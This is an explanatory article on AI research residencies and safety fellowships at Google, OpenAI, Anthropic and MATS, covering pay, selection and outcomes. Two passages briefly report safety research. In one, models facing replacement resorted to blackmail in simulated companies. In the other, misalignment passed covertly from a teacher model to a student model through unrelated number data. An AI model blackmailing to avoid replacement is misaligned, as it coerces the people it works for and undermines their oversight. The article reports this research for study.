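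Hehir wanted people with research experience in fields such as physics, applied mathematics or neuroscience. People who already did core AI research were supposed to apply for ordinary jobs. OpenAI required no degree, and had hired professional poker players because of their grasp of statistics. But it tested applicants on mathematics and programming, and Hehir said the technical standard was as high as for permanent staff.

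In the 2024 discussion, a participant again raised the complaint about credentials, asking whether people from outside the most famous universities had a chance. Brydon Eastman, a former resident with a PhD in mathematics, said his cohort had come from a range of institutions and included someone who had dropped out of McGill University. He thought a good portfolio of projects counted for more than a degree. His account is encouraging, but it covers only one cohort.

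OpenAI has not published a conversion rate. Hehir called it "really high" and said every resident who received an offer had accepted, but Eastman put the "survival rate" in his cohort at about 50%. He thought those who missed out had often spent too long perfecting an idea before getting any results. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reported that nearly every resident who performed well got an offer, but this does not show how many performed well. A physicist who leaves a secure post for the Residency probably faces a substantial risk of having to look for another job after six months.

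OpenAI advertised the latest round on December 1, 2025, in *Residency 2026* (2025). It offered residents $18,300 a month plus equity, which Google and Facebook had not given theirs. OpenAI now called the program a "talent discovery engine" and sought startup founders and Olympiad competitors as well as scientists from other fields. It was more cautious about jobs, saying only that it might consider "some" residents for one, depending on their performance and the company's needs. By mid-2026 applications had closed, and the grants website Granted AI found no new round. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Safety Fellowship for outside researchers who want to work on safety.

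## Fellowships for AI safety research

In December 2024 Anthropic announced that it would pay 10 to 15 outsiders to spend six months on AI safety research. OpenAI announced its own Safety Fellowship in April 2026. Like Google's residents, fellows in both programs join in cohorts, work with mentors, and can come from other fields. Unlike the residents, they aren't company employees, and they stay for months instead of a year. Both companies also set up their programs only for safety research, while Google's residents could work on almost any problem in machine learning.

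Anthropic based its program on about a dozen projects that its researchers had finished with external collaborators over the previous year, many of which were published at top venues. One studied whether debates between more persuasive language models lead to more truthful answers. Anthropic concluded that it could speed up its safety research by supporting technically skilled people in their first attempts at it, whatever their previous experience. It also thought that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in the field but unsure how to enter it. Google had made a similar argument about deep learning in 2015.

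### From one pilot to several cohorts a year

Anthropic planned to match the first fellows with projects and mentors in March 2025. It aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career technical professionals, though people at any career stage could apply. It wanted every fellow to finish the program as first or joint first author of a paper. Topics included adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand attempts to make them misbehave, and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose knowledge may exceed their supervisors'.

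For the next cohort, due to start in October 2025, Anthropic promised only about two months, with another four if the collaboration was going well. The stipend was $2,100 a week, and a third-party firm employed the fellows and gave them access to medical insurance and a retirement plan. This was a lot to ask of the mid-career people Anthropic had hoped to attract, since anyone who left a job for the fellowship could count on only roughly $18,000 before the company decided whether to extend it.

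Anthropic changed the terms again for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, offering four months at $3,850 a week, with a possible extension. The stipend totals a little more than $65,000, according to Rumage's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for compute, almost as much as their pay. They work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely in the United States, Britain or Canada. They need permission to work in one of those countries, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

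Fellows mainly use infrastructure from outside Anthropic, such as open-source models and public APIs, which let customers send requests to a company's models. Other researchers can therefore repeat much of the work. However, fellows have little chance to examine a model before its release or to study how Anthropic trains Claude, and answering some safety questions probably requires that access.

Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, publications or experience in machine learning, but it tests programming. In the 2025 round, applicants took a 90-minute coding test and a 55-minute technical interview that involved no machine learning. Those who advanced had a short research discussion and spent five hours on a take-home project. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), cleverhack's directory of such programs, cites a May 2026 estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants.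 That is close to the rate in the first year of Google's residency, which accepted one in eighty.

### What the fellows produced

In its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. Rumage attributes the 80% figure to the first cohort, which is plausible because the second was not due to start until October 2025. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, and Anthropic reported that over 65% of fellows had published work from the program and over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company full-time.

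These two sets of figures don't show that results got worse, and they shouldn't be averaged. Anthropic had planned at most 15 places in the pilot, so one fellow could change its rates by about seven percentage points. The later publication rate covers everyone since early 2025, including the pilot, so an average would count the first fellows twice and give about a dozen people the same weight as 200. The measures also differ, because a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it and can turn down a job offer. Some recent fellows may also have papers that haven't been published yet. Rumage put the share of fellows with offers at 25% to 50% in previous cohorts, but a fair comparison would need separate results for each cohort, which Anthropic hasn't published.

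One of the fellows' projects was "Subliminal Learning" (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, whose mentors included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. The researchers had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers and users intend, passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had rigorously filtered the data.

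The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model, the network from which developers make more specialized versions. The trait therefore seems to depend on something inside that shared network and not on a coded message about owls in the numbers, which a student built on a different base model could presumably have learned too. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and checking that output for harmful content might not be enough to stop a bad trait from spreading.

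In another project, fellows tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail.

### Beyond safety

Anthropic began to widen the program in its second year by advertising a fellowship in AI security, for researchers and engineers who would help defenders use AI to protect software. By June 2026 Rumage counted five tracks, all still open to applicants for January 2027, according to USC Viterbi (2026). Besides safety and security, the tracks are reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and economics and policy. Work on reinforcement learning or faster systems can help with safety, but it can also make models more capable. Anthropic doesn't break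 down its figures by track, so the 200 fellows may include people who did no safety research.

In October 2026 Anthropic recruited for a separate fellowship, described in *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. The fellows will spend four months from January 2027 evaluating and improving Claude's abilities in their own subjects, with access to internal evaluation tools. A philosopher might write hard ethical cases, and an economist might write modelling problems with known answers. Applicants must have a PhD, be finishing one, or have equivalent research experience, and they must already use Claude in their daily work. Anthropic mentions AI safety as one of the areas that need this kind of judgment, but much of the job looks like product development.

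Anthropic then brought back the older name with the Anthropic Residency, a placement for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. It took applications until November 22, 2026, and didn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic will give residents a mentor, a compute budget, talks, and time to study on their own. It prefers them to work in its San Francisco offices, whereas fellows have workspaces outside the company. The longest placement is half as long as Google's standard one.

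| Anthropic program | Length | Pay as a yearly rate | Intended applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 4 months | About $200,000 | Mostly people with strong technical backgrounds |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | 4 months | $300,000–500,000 | Experts in philosophy, law, economics and related fields |
| Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–500,000 | Established technical leaders |

### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

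OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. That is just under five months, although Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) gives the length as six. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work remotely or at Constellation, a Berkeley center that also hosts Anthropic's fellows. They receive support for compute and a monthly stipend, but OpenAI's announcement did not include the amount. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems).

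OpenAI invited applications from computer scientists, social scientists, and specialists in privacy, cybersecurity and human–computer interaction. The fellowship's priorities include testing models for safety, supervising AI agents that act on their own, and preventing severe misuse. Fellows get credits for OpenAI's public API but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI had presented its Residency as a way to get a permanent job, but it did not mention permanent jobs when it announced the fellowship.

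The fellowship drew criticism for its timing. OpenAI announced it hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. OpenAI had announced the superalignment team in 2023, pledging 20% of its compute over four years, and closed it in May 2024. It closed the AGI-readiness team that October. Farrow noted the timing of the fellowship announcement on social media. The Next Web added that OpenAI was directing outsiders toward safety questions "at arm's length" instead of rebuilding its own teams.

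The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI created the fellowship in response to the article. OpenAI had already set dates and arranged workspace at Constellation when it announced the program, and those arrangements must have taken longer than a few hours. It could still have chosen the announcement date in response to the article, since the reporters had contacted the company while working on the story. OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web published its report, and it doesn't seem to have responded to the criticism of the timing either.

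The lack of internal access is a bigger problem if OpenAI means the fellowship to make up for the lost teams. Fellows can look for failures in models that OpenAI has already released, but they can't inspect its training methods or stop a release. OpenAI also hasn't explained what it will do with their findings. The fellows may well produce good research, but a team inside the company could act on problems that they would never see.

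OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25, and the first cohort should now be a little over halfway through the fellowship. The company does not appear to have published the fellows' names, number, or results.

### MATS and the origins of the fellowships

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is another possible model for these programs. This independent program began in late 2021, three years before Anthropic announced its pilot. Participants now spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London doing full-time research with a mentor from a major AI lab, and some extend their stay by 6 to 12 months. They receive $1,250 a week, about a third of what Anthropic pays, along with help with housing and $2,000 a week for compute. cleverhack calls MATS the largest and best-known technical program in AI safety and reports that it often leads to jobs at AI labs, but doesn't give cohort sizes or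 the share of participants who get such jobs.

Other independent programs use a similar format. LASR Labs runs 13-week projects in London, and the ERA fellowship in Cambridge lasts ten weeks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships resemble these programs more than Google's year-long residency because they are short and focus on safety, and participants usually try to finish one project.

The independent programs and the companies also share people. MATS lists Tomek Korbak and Micah Carroll as a mentoring team, and Carroll works on OpenAI's safety team. One research programs team at Constellation supports the Anthropic Fellows Program, OpenAI's fellowship and Constellation's own five-month Astra Fellowship. Constellation also manages applications and interviews for Anthropic. The company fellowships may resemble each other partly because the same people help run them.

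None of the organizers seems to have credited Google's residency as a model. Anthropic said its fellowship grew out of earlier collaborations, and described its new residency as an adaptation of that fellowship. OpenAI named no earlier program when it announced the Safety Fellowship, not even its own Scholars and Fellows programs. Neither company credited MATS, so MATS's influence is also unproven, but people who mentored for MATS could easily have brought its methods to their employers, and there is no comparable link to Google's program.

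### Training for the field or for the sponsor?

Anthropic argues that AI safety needs "a broader pool of researchers", and its fellowship has probably helped to provide one. Rumage similarly argues that the program gives a chance to people who haven't published anything or found the right mentor. Most fellows have not joined Anthropic, but the company reports that it has supported many of them in doing safety work at other organizations. One group of fellows released open-source tools that partly reveal the steps a language model takes internally to reach an answer.

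The fellowship is also an important source of staff for Anthropic. When recruiting someone to run it, the company wrote that the fellowship and similar programs had recently led to "a majority" of both its Alignment Science team's research papers and its new hires, as preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program Lead, Alignment Science*. Anthropic also looks for applicants interested in working there full-time.

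A fellowship can both recruit for the company and widen the field, since a physicist who becomes a safety researcher at Anthropic adds to the number of people doing safety research. But universities and non-profits may find it hard to compete for the same people, and someone who joins a company is less free to criticize it. As with Google's residents, it is also unclear how many of the fellows would have entered the field anyway.

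Anthropic also has a large say in what fellows study, asking them to work on projects that fit its research priorities. Its mentors propose ideas, and the fellows choose among them and help develop them. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), a study of the projects at MATS and three other independent programs, describes such projects as "more like a bet than a menu." They show which kinds of research the field expects to need from newcomers, and when one company draws up the list, it makes that prediction for everyone it trains.

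Some of the research has been directly useful to Anthropic. One fellow developed a method that needs only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's own models. The public benefits too, but a project that no Anthropic mentor wants to supervise has little chance of starting. Anthropic doesn't suppress every embarrassing result, though. It let fellows publish the blackmail experiments, in which its own models were among those that behaved badly.

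MATS now has a residency that gives researchers more independence. Up to 30 people a year join to pursue their own research agendas for 6 to 24 months, and the residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Even so, its advisers include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People from many backgrounds can apply, but they need a serious research plan, and most newcomers would probably have to do a shorter fellowship first.
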